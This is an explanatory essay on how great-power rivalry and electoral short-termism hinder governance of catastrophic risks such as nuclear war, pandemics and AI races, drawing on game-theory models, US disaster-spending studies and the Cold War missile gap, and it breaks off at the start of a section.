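# How Great-Power Rivalry and Short-Term Electoral Pressure Block the Governance of Catastrophic Risk

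## How rivalry and elections can block protection against catastrophe

The governance of catastrophic risk consists of the treaties, laws, inspections and budgets that governments use to guard against very large disasters. It covers nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Officials have sometimes accepted that a technology could kill millions of people and had a remedy available, but failed to adopt it, or adopted it and later let it lapse.

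Explanations of why governments fail to protect against catastrophe often cite great-power rivalry and electoral pressure. Great-power rivalry is military and economic competition among the strongest states, in which each fears the others' relative gains. A government in that position may refuse a limit that would make it safer because the limit might help its rival more. Politicians who face voters every few years have reason to prefer spending with visible results, which protection against a rare disaster seldom has. Both pressures usually appear alongside industry lobbying, technical difficulty and honest disagreement about the danger, so identifying what blocked a particular measure takes some care.

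### Terms and thresholds

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin people on a very large scale, and nuclear war is the clearest example. The threshold varies between papers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets it at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at harm to about a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible, and reserves the word "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which polled 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, uses a much lower threshold, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a severe hurricane can cause.

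These differences affect what a quoted probability means. The experts gave a 16.6% chance that "competitive dynamics" would cause catastrophic harm within five years if current practice continued. The term refers to AI developers or states rushing out unsafe systems to gain an advantage. The figure is an average of opinions and uses the lower threshold for catastrophe, so it isn't a one-in-six chance of 100 million deaths.

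Governance fails when parties could have adopted rules that would have made them safer, but the rules are never made, collapse, or remain in name only. For example, two neighbouring states might have laboratories that study the same lethal virus. A rule requiring each state to tell the other about an accident within a day would protect both and place little burden on either. Governance has failed if they never adopt the rule, or if they adopt it and then stop following it.

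Deadlock is a governance failure that lasts because no party able to end it gains by moving first. The neighbours are in deadlock if each would report accidents if the other did, but whichever reported first, alone, would face closed borders and bad headlines. In 2026 Chatham House, the London research institute, applied the word to AI. It said that Washington saw no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could choose to regulate them at home, and that Beijing could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

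Short-termism means giving more weight to costs and benefits that come before the next election than to larger ones that come after it. For example, a mayor might delay repairing a flood wall until after the election, despite knowing that the delay will make the repair more expensive.

### Rivalry as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the problem between rivals compactly. Suppose that states A and B could each build a powerful and dangerous technology, and that each can either hold back or race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the following payoffs for the situation as advocates of racing see it, with A's payoff first in each cell. The numbers show only how each state ranks the outcomes.

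| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

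Now change the numbers.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Holding back is now A's best choice if B holds back (5 rather than 3), and racing is still its best choice if B races (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives A 5*p* on average and racing gives it 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. Assurance is therefore enough to produce cooperation without threats, provided it gives A good grounds for believing that B will hold back.

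So the remedy depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a treaty's main purpose is to provide information. Verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement, can raise *p* above the threshold, although inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see secrets. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, information alone changes nothing, and the parties must alter the payoffs. A sanction that took 1.5 points from a lone racer would cut the reward for cheating from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 that each party gets from mutual restraint, and would turn the game in the first table into a stag hunt.

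Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the two states in the first table meet round after round, and each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. A state that cheats gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later one, while a state that keeps cooperating gets 3 every round. Cooperating therefore serves a state at least as well as cheating if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. Political scientists call that weight the shadow of the future. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, looks at ways to lengthen it and notes that each side must also be able to tell cooperation from defection.

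People disagree about which table fits the real competition over AI because they judge a few of the payoffs differently. Those who want their country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field, believe that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three payoffs to get from the first table to the second. They lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste adds dangers that would harm the winner too. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals could steal a model or sabotage the project before its lead became decisive. And they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Someone who thinks a short lead would be decisive will reject the second change, and with it much of the conclusion.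 They also leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, although the payoffs in their second table imply that it should race too.

### The security dilemma

States face problems that Rousseau's hunters do not. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known account of one of them. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and because no world government exists to reassure them, they respond in kind. Barring the windows of a house threatens nobody, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size inevitably endangered any country with a coast, a merchant fleet or colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw a threat to its existence, while Germans knew that their trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

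Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose by being exploited, which is the zero in the tables above. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People disagree about AI in much the same way. The dilemma also eases when defence is easier than attack, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. Defensive and offensive uses of an AI model are hard to tell apart, since one system can serve both.

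Leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, and that feeling can narrow the options they consider. Jervis reproduces an example, a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranked three outcomes, in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built, and concluded in favour of building. It left out a fourth outcome, in which neither built and both saved the money.

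### A model of a race

The tables allow only two moves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, instead lets each competitor choose how careful to be. Its model has become a standard starting point for later work on AI races.

A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while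 one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The case of two teams with full information can be worked by hand. Say the leader is ahead in capability by *d* and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must drop its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be roughly *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower's payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

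*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore keeps its safety at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same rule.

With a lead of *d* = 0.2 and full enmity, *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The leader can go no higher without being overtaken. At 0.5, the follower would get 0.3 by overtaking and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying put, so it is indifferent. If the leader moved up to 0.6, the follower would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.36 by staying put, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. The leader runs a large risk of a disaster it does not want because a more careful leader would lose to a less careful follower. *Superintelligence and the Triple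 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a political version of high enmity, in which officials tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk over all possible draws of capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the ceiling *µ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
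|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes a weak and desperate winner less likely. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because none can discover that a rival is close behind.

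That last result deserves caution because it assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and let a lead raise the odds of victory by a larger or smaller amount. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead nearly decides the outcome. States take fewer risks when they learn they are far apart, and this outweighs the added risk when they learn they are close. The difference matters greatly for treaty design, since transparency is usually what a treaty has to offer.

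The model also assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that the race happens once, and that nobody can inspect, bargain or punish. It caps enmity at 1, so a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last limit. It gives two states a choice between pausing and racing, sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, and lets the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. Four situations are possible, depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be and how far one is ahead of the other. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause. If they think the harm would be low and they are nearly level, both race, as in the older model. The other two situations fall between these. One is a stag hunt, where both prefer a mutual pause but each fears being the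 only one to keep it. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The perceived harm matters most, so changing how bad the states think a catastrophe would be can change which situation they are in.

There is little evidence on whether people behave as such models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The preregistered predictions were that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' taste for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory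 analysis of 338 participants, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. There were signs that falling behind had the same effect, but the link with race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Because the setback affected only the player who took the risk, the experiment provides evidence about the fear of falling behind but not about how people treat a disaster that everyone would share.

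### How elections shorten horizons

None of these models includes voters. The example of the mayor and the flood wall, with invented figures, shows what elections add. The repair costs $10 million. Without it, the town has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would do $100 million of damage, so the repair saves an average of $2 million a year, or $40 million over twenty years. But the next election is two years away, and by then the town will have paid the full $10 million for an expected saving of only $4 million.

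The mayor's position is worse than that, because voters do not see expected savings. There is about a 96% chance that no flood comes in those two years. In that case, a town with a sound wall looks the same on polling day as a town with a crumbling one, except that it has spent $10 million. At 2% a year, it takes about 34 years before a flood becomes more likely than not, so when one does come, a later mayor will probably be in office and get the credit for a dry town instead of the mayor who paid for the wall.

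The history of US disaster spending offers some evidence of how far real voters behave like this, but there are reasons to doubt a simple account. Voters can strongly want protection. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation to which some of them belong, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A government may still not act on that wish if few people base their vote on it. Unelected rulers can also have short horizons, since a ruler who fears a coup next year will pay little attention to a flood thirty years away.

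A disaster can temporarily reverse the calculation by showing the harm that inaction causes. Chatham House expects any binding rules on AI to follow such a crisis, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl and banking rules followed the 2008 crash, but it adds that crises have not reliably produced good rules. This pattern offers little comfort for the largest risks, because the first disaster may be the one the rules were meant to prevent.

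### How the two pressures combine

Rivalry and elections can act separately, but each can also make the other worse, most directly through campaign politics. In the stag hunt described earlier, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state and racing alone is worth 3. The head of government in state A may face an opponent who will accuse any leader who holds back of letting the country fall behind. If that accusation loses the leader votes worth 3 points, then for the leader mutual restraint is worth only 2 and restraint while B races is worth −3. Racing is still worth 3 if B holds back and 1 if B also races. Racing is therefore the leader's better choice whatever B does, which makes the leader's situation a prisoner's dilemma even though the country is still in a stag hunt.

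A milder version, in which voters punish the leader only if the rival races ahead, also makes restraint harder. Mutual restraint is still worth 5 to the leader, but the payoff for showing restraint while the rival races falls from 0 to −3. The leader must then be two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back, up from one-third. As a result, the government may reject restraint even when inspections give enough assurance to make it in the country's interest.

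The accusation can work even if it is false, and people other than candidates can use it. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* observes that actors within states have incentives to encourage competition between those states. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a belief among policymakers that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. When some US politicians sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, its backers warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. They were using rivalry as an argument in a domestic dispute, and an outsider cannot easily tell how many of them were motivated by it.

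Short horizons also weaken cooperation that depends on repetition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, restraint held as long as each coming round counted for at least half as much as the one before. A leader who cares little about anything beyond the next election gives future rounds less weight than that and cheats, even with a partner who would have cooperated for decades. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect in a more elaborate model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm's AI outpaces safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, only a measured pace is stable, and in between either can last. The less the firms discount future profits, the wider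 the range of conditions in which a measured pace can hold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only that their results might carry over to the United States and China. Comparing a firm's discount rate to a politician's electoral calendar is a further analogy, though a natural one.

Elections in one country also weaken its partner's reason to keep an agreement. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may lapse when power changes hands. Suppose a state gives each round 0.8 times the weight of the one before. It would keep an agreement with a permanent government. But if each round carries a 40% chance that an election abroad will end the agreement, the effective weight falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just below the 0.5 that restraint requires.

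Electoral pressure can also make restraint easier. A candidate may win votes by accusing an opponent of recklessness, in which case the penalty in the stag hunt falls on racing. Politicians help shape whether voters fear the rival or the technology more.

### Four questions to put to a case

Four questions make it harder to blame a failed agreement on a rival or an election just because one was present at the time.

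1. Did the parties accept the danger? A government that honestly thought the risk small needed no rival and no election to refuse a remedy. Budgets and private papers are better evidence here than speeches, which may be moves in a negotiation.

2. Was a workable remedy on offer? There has to have been something to adopt, such as a draft text, a method of inspection or a line in a budget. An option can also be missing because officials never wrote it down, as with the railway that neither Britain nor Russia had to build.

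3. What stopped it? The answer should name an actor and, where there was one, a veto point, meaning a stage at which one actor or a minority can stop a measure. A consensus rule in an international negotiation is one example, and a two-thirds vote in the US Senate is another. Stated reasons need checking against interests, since a company that dislikes a costly rule can cite a foreign rival as readily as a general can.

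4. Would it have failed without rivalry or elections? Nobody can rerun history, but comparisons help. If a government that holds no competitive elections refused the same inspections as one that does, elections cannot be the whole explanation. If a similar measure failed where no rival stood to gain, rivalry cannot be. Chatham House's own list of obstacles to AI rules includes several that might survive a thaw between Washington and Beijing: companies with commercial reasons to resist, regulators without the staff or computing power to test a model, and governments that cannot agree on the facts.

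## Disaster preparedness in the United States and what voters reward

US spending on floods, storms and earthquakes makes it possible to study electoral pressure separately from great-power rivalry, because no foreign rival gains when a county builds a levee. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in damage to US property and crops. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters and $195 million a year on preparedness, which includes flood control and emergency training. These figures come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the standard work on whether voters cause the imbalance.

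In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. This fell to 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election, or 1 cent excluding fire department grants, which mostly concerned terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims afterwards.

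### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra matched votes, federal spending and disaster damage in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each county and election:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote share

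Damage and spending cover the three years before the election. Each enters as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, which keeps a few huge disasters from dominating the results. The county effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a place, such as its usual flood risk, so the equation compares each county with itself over time. The year effect accounts for national conditions such as the economy.

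Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. The estimate of *β*₂ was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the party's vote share. This is roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval includes a small positive effect, but its upper end is less than a sixth of the estimated effect of relief.

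Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more disaster relief. The equation controls for past votes, but a president who sends relief to a county may also court its voters in other ways, which could explain some of the apparent reward for relief.

The voters in these results were not short-sighted in the most obvious sense, since relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, which would have let the incumbent claim the credit. Large projects won none either. The form of the spending mattered more. Direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, while relief for whole communities, such as debris removal, did not. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether people would also reward preparedness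 money paid to them directly, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending took that form.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra tested whether the neglected spending was worthwhile by comparing damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more on preparedness was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. That is a saving of about $7.37 per dollar spent in a single cycle.

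A levee keeps working after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed depreciation of 6% a year and interest of 4%, which together divide the benefit by about 1.17 × 1.26 = 1.474 every four years. The future benefits then add up to $7.37 ÷ (1.474 − 1), or a little over $15.

The $15 figure has since been widely cited, but the standard error of the damage estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next project would save less if the government did the most urgent ones first. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* puts expert estimates at $4 to $15. Preparedness pays for itself across both ranges, so the low spending needs an explanation.

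### What people say they want

A vote for president combines many judgements, so many people may want disaster preparedness even in counties where presidential votes don't reward it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% said the government should put prevention first, 20% said relief and the rest gave another answer. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A follow-up survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when the Covid-19 pandemic was less prominent, found similar support for prevention, about five percentage points lower.

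People sometimes improvise answers about subjects they have never considered, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that respondents' opinions were settled. Respondents wrote down their thoughts on disaster spending before seeing any mention of prevention or relief in the survey, and 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Counterarguments weakened support for each priority by a similar, modest amount.

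Respondents also rated a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others had declined to. Extra spending on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.

Actual votes give some support to these answers. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums specifically on natural disaster prevention that state legislatures put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of such referendums on any subject over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put the rate below average. The study also defined prevention generously, counting among the nine a measure that let Louisiana use a reserve fund for state costs in federally declared disasters. Still, voters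 approved some large sums, including about $4 billion in bonds for levees and other flood control in California.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found opinion more evenly divided when they asked people to split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpreted this as a preference for spending less than half on preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues later cited the same number as evidence of support for it. Actual spending supports the second interpretation, because preparedness received only about 6% of the combined federal total in Healy and Malhotra's data.

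Bechtel and Mannino's survey of 2,618 Americans also tested the common idea that people learn from disasters. Respondents who had lived through a disaster did not support preparedness more than others did, whether exposure was measured by their own accounts or by records of injuries and damage in their counties. Support was higher among more patient respondents.

Telling respondents how much preparedness could save had a modest effect. Some read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $49 million to preparedness, compared with $44 million among respondents who had not read this. In a separate experiment on a proposed flood dam, cutting the price from $14 million to $2 million raised support by only half a point on a ten-point scale.

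### How people can want prevention and not vote for it

The election results and the surveys can be consistent, because a resident who wants a levee may never learn who paid for it and may vote on the economy.

Successful prevention is hard to see. Even if a flood comes and the mayor's wall from the previous section holds, residents would have to know how far the water would have reached without the wall to value it. They can value a relief cheque without knowing this, and it arrives when reporters are already covering the disaster.

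FEMA's Project Impact shows that good results may do little to protect a programme from cancellation. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day the Nisqually earthquake struck the Puget Sound area. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage there.

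Experiments remove this difficulty by telling people what the government has done. Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly how the governor had spent the money. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), participants read about a fictional community facing a flood and rated either a relief policy or a prevention policy. Those who rated relief were no more supportive than those who rated prevention. The preference for relief that the election results suggest seems to disappear when people are equally informed about both kinds of spending.

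Without such information, voters may judge preparedness by party. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* reports a poll in which 63% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats were confident in the federal government's readiness for disasters.

Poor visibility doesn't explain everything. Clearing debris from a street is easy to see, yet Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward that kind of relief either. People may approve of a public benefit without caring enough to change their vote, whereas a payment to their own household might change it. People judging the hypothetical governor also had no party label, scandals or economic record to distract them from disaster spending.

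Distrust of officials may also explain why voters favor relief over prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model of why elected governments struggle to adopt prevention. Gilens and colleagues group it with work in which voters hold back because officials could waste or steal prevention money. Respondents in the Gilens study gave that worry only moderate weight as a reason to prefer relief.

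Politicians may add to the problem. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators as well as the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same research shows that legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. On this evidence, voters do want preparedness, but a legislator who thinks it wins few votes is probably correct and may neglect it for that reason.

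The evidence that voters reward preparedness only weakly is stronger than the evidence for any one cause. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not check whether voters reward the preparedness spending they hear about. The surveys also took place about two decades after the elections, and opinion may have changed in between.

### What each explanation implies for reform

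If voters prefer relief, telling them more about preparedness will achieve little, and reformers would need to protect preparedness funding from electoral pressure. They could reserve a fixed share of disaster budgets for it, or let one of the bodies meant to correct short-termism decide how much to spend on it. A later section examines these bodies.

If voters want prevention but fail to notice it, governments should make it more visible. Referendums do this by asking every voter about a single project. Project Impact may also have done this. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9% more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

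If voters respond mainly to what they receive themselves, a grant to strengthen a family's roof might win votes that a levee would not. Only a tiny share of preparedness money has gone to individuals, so this idea is almost untested.

If legislators are wrong about what voters want, better polling could correct them cheaply. Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, takes this view in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* and urges officials to feel "emboldened" to invest. That advice relies heavily on the hypothetical governor, and some evidence from real politicians is less encouraging. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit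 their districts, and that this shift was associated with a loss of votes at later elections. The shift occurred mainly among members with safe seats. Environmental regulation is more divisive than flood control, so supporting levees may not lose votes in the same way.

Timing matters under all of these explanations because public attention fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as the top concern. Governments' attention can fade too. After Hurricane Betsy hit the city in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of levees and other flood protection, due for completion in 1978. It was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

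### The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Underspending on flood preparedness costs billions of dollars. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States also spends far too little to guard against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They show that the interests of people alive now can justify spending more, using methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Many arguments for preventing human extinction appeal instead to the vast number of people who might live in the future.

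The argument starts from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for this value in 2021 was about $7 million, and its main figure was $11.8 million.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to derive a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. They propose a package that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

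1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
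4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share is worth about $517 billion, which still exceeds the $400 billion cost.

These assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, and with the main value of life and a 3% discount rate, the total benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The assumed reduction in risk is the hardest part to check because there is no record of past global catastrophes from which to estimate it, whereas Healy and Malhotra could estimate the benefit of flood control from decades of damage. Counting only people alive now, the package breaks even if it cuts risk by only about 0.077 percentage points, or 4% of the 1.85% total. If the true risk were a tenth of the estimated 1.85%, the package would have to remove about 42% of it to break even under the same cautious assumptions.

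Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would accept a policy of this kind because it would cost them little more than their own interests justify. However, the value of a statistical life is estimated mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and those workers can see both the danger and the money. Voters may not see that a risk has fallen or know which official reduced it. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters did not punish preparedness spending, but this spending averaged $195 million a year. The proposed package would cost up to $40 billion a year, enough for its opponents to make an issue of the taxes.

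### Disasters that no voter has experienced

Bechtel and Mannino's results give some reason to think that people could support protection against unfamiliar dangers. If living through a disaster does not make people keener on preparedness, lacking that experience may be less of an obstacle than it appears. Gilens and colleagues point out that Americans also strongly support defence spending, which prepares for uncertain threats and brings few obvious benefits in peacetime. However, foreign rivals provide a justification for defence spending that flood control lacks.

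Other findings apply less well to catastrophic risks. The information that moved Bechtel and Mannino's respondents was about Katrina, a disaster they could remember. Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses could build support for preparedness without difficult predictions about future ones. No engineered pandemic has killed billions, so there are no past losses to cite. Gilens and colleagues found nearly equal support in 2023 for preventing natural disasters and public health disasters, but their respondents had just lived through Covid-19. A later section covers voters' views of AI in 2026, which raise the same doubt about whether concerns expressed in polls will affect votes.

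Politicians also face a different choice when the risk is a catastrophe that could kill most of humanity. A president who neglects a levee can still win votes with relief after a flood, but nobody could organise much relief after most of humanity had died. The temptation beforehand is to spend the money on something else entirely, which Healy and Malhotra's comparison of relief with preparedness doesn't measure.

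Prevention is also harder to see when the risk is a global catastrophe. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, spending $400 billion raises the chance of getting through the decade without one from 98.15% to 98.25%. The money has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference, and even then voters would see only an ordinary decade. Floods, by contrast, test defenses from time to time, so engineers can point to walls that held.

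Politicians may therefore find it easier to justify some of the same measures as protection against smaller disasters. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the pandemic part of their package would be worthwhile even if it only reduced the risk of another Covid-19. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a repeat from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost. A politician could defend that spending by pointing to a disaster that voters remember.

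## The missile gap and the multiple-warhead missile, 1957 to 1975

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. By September 1961 the US government knew that the Soviet Union had no such lead, but the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In the 1970s it fitted more than half of them with three warheads each, after failing to agree with the Soviet Union on a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Unlike the disaster budgets in the previous section, these decisions involved a foreign rival as well as voters, and declassified records show officials weighing both.

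### The alarm of 1957

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first two artificial satellites that autumn. President Eisenhower already had a panel studying how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. That group, the Security Resources Panel (1957), better known as the Gaither committee, warned in November that the Soviet threat could become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It mainly feared that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers at their bases. It wanted the government to increase the initial US ICBM force from 80 to 600 missiles.

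Eisenhower's officials accepted only part of the panel's recommendations. Together, they would have cost $44 billion over five years, more than a year's military spending at the time. *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, a January 1958 paper for the National Security Council, gives the Defense Department's plan as 130 ICBMs by mid-1963.

The secret report soon reached the newspapers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that when Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In this odd form of the security dilemma, a boast was enough to frighten the other side into arming.

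### Forecasts and photographs

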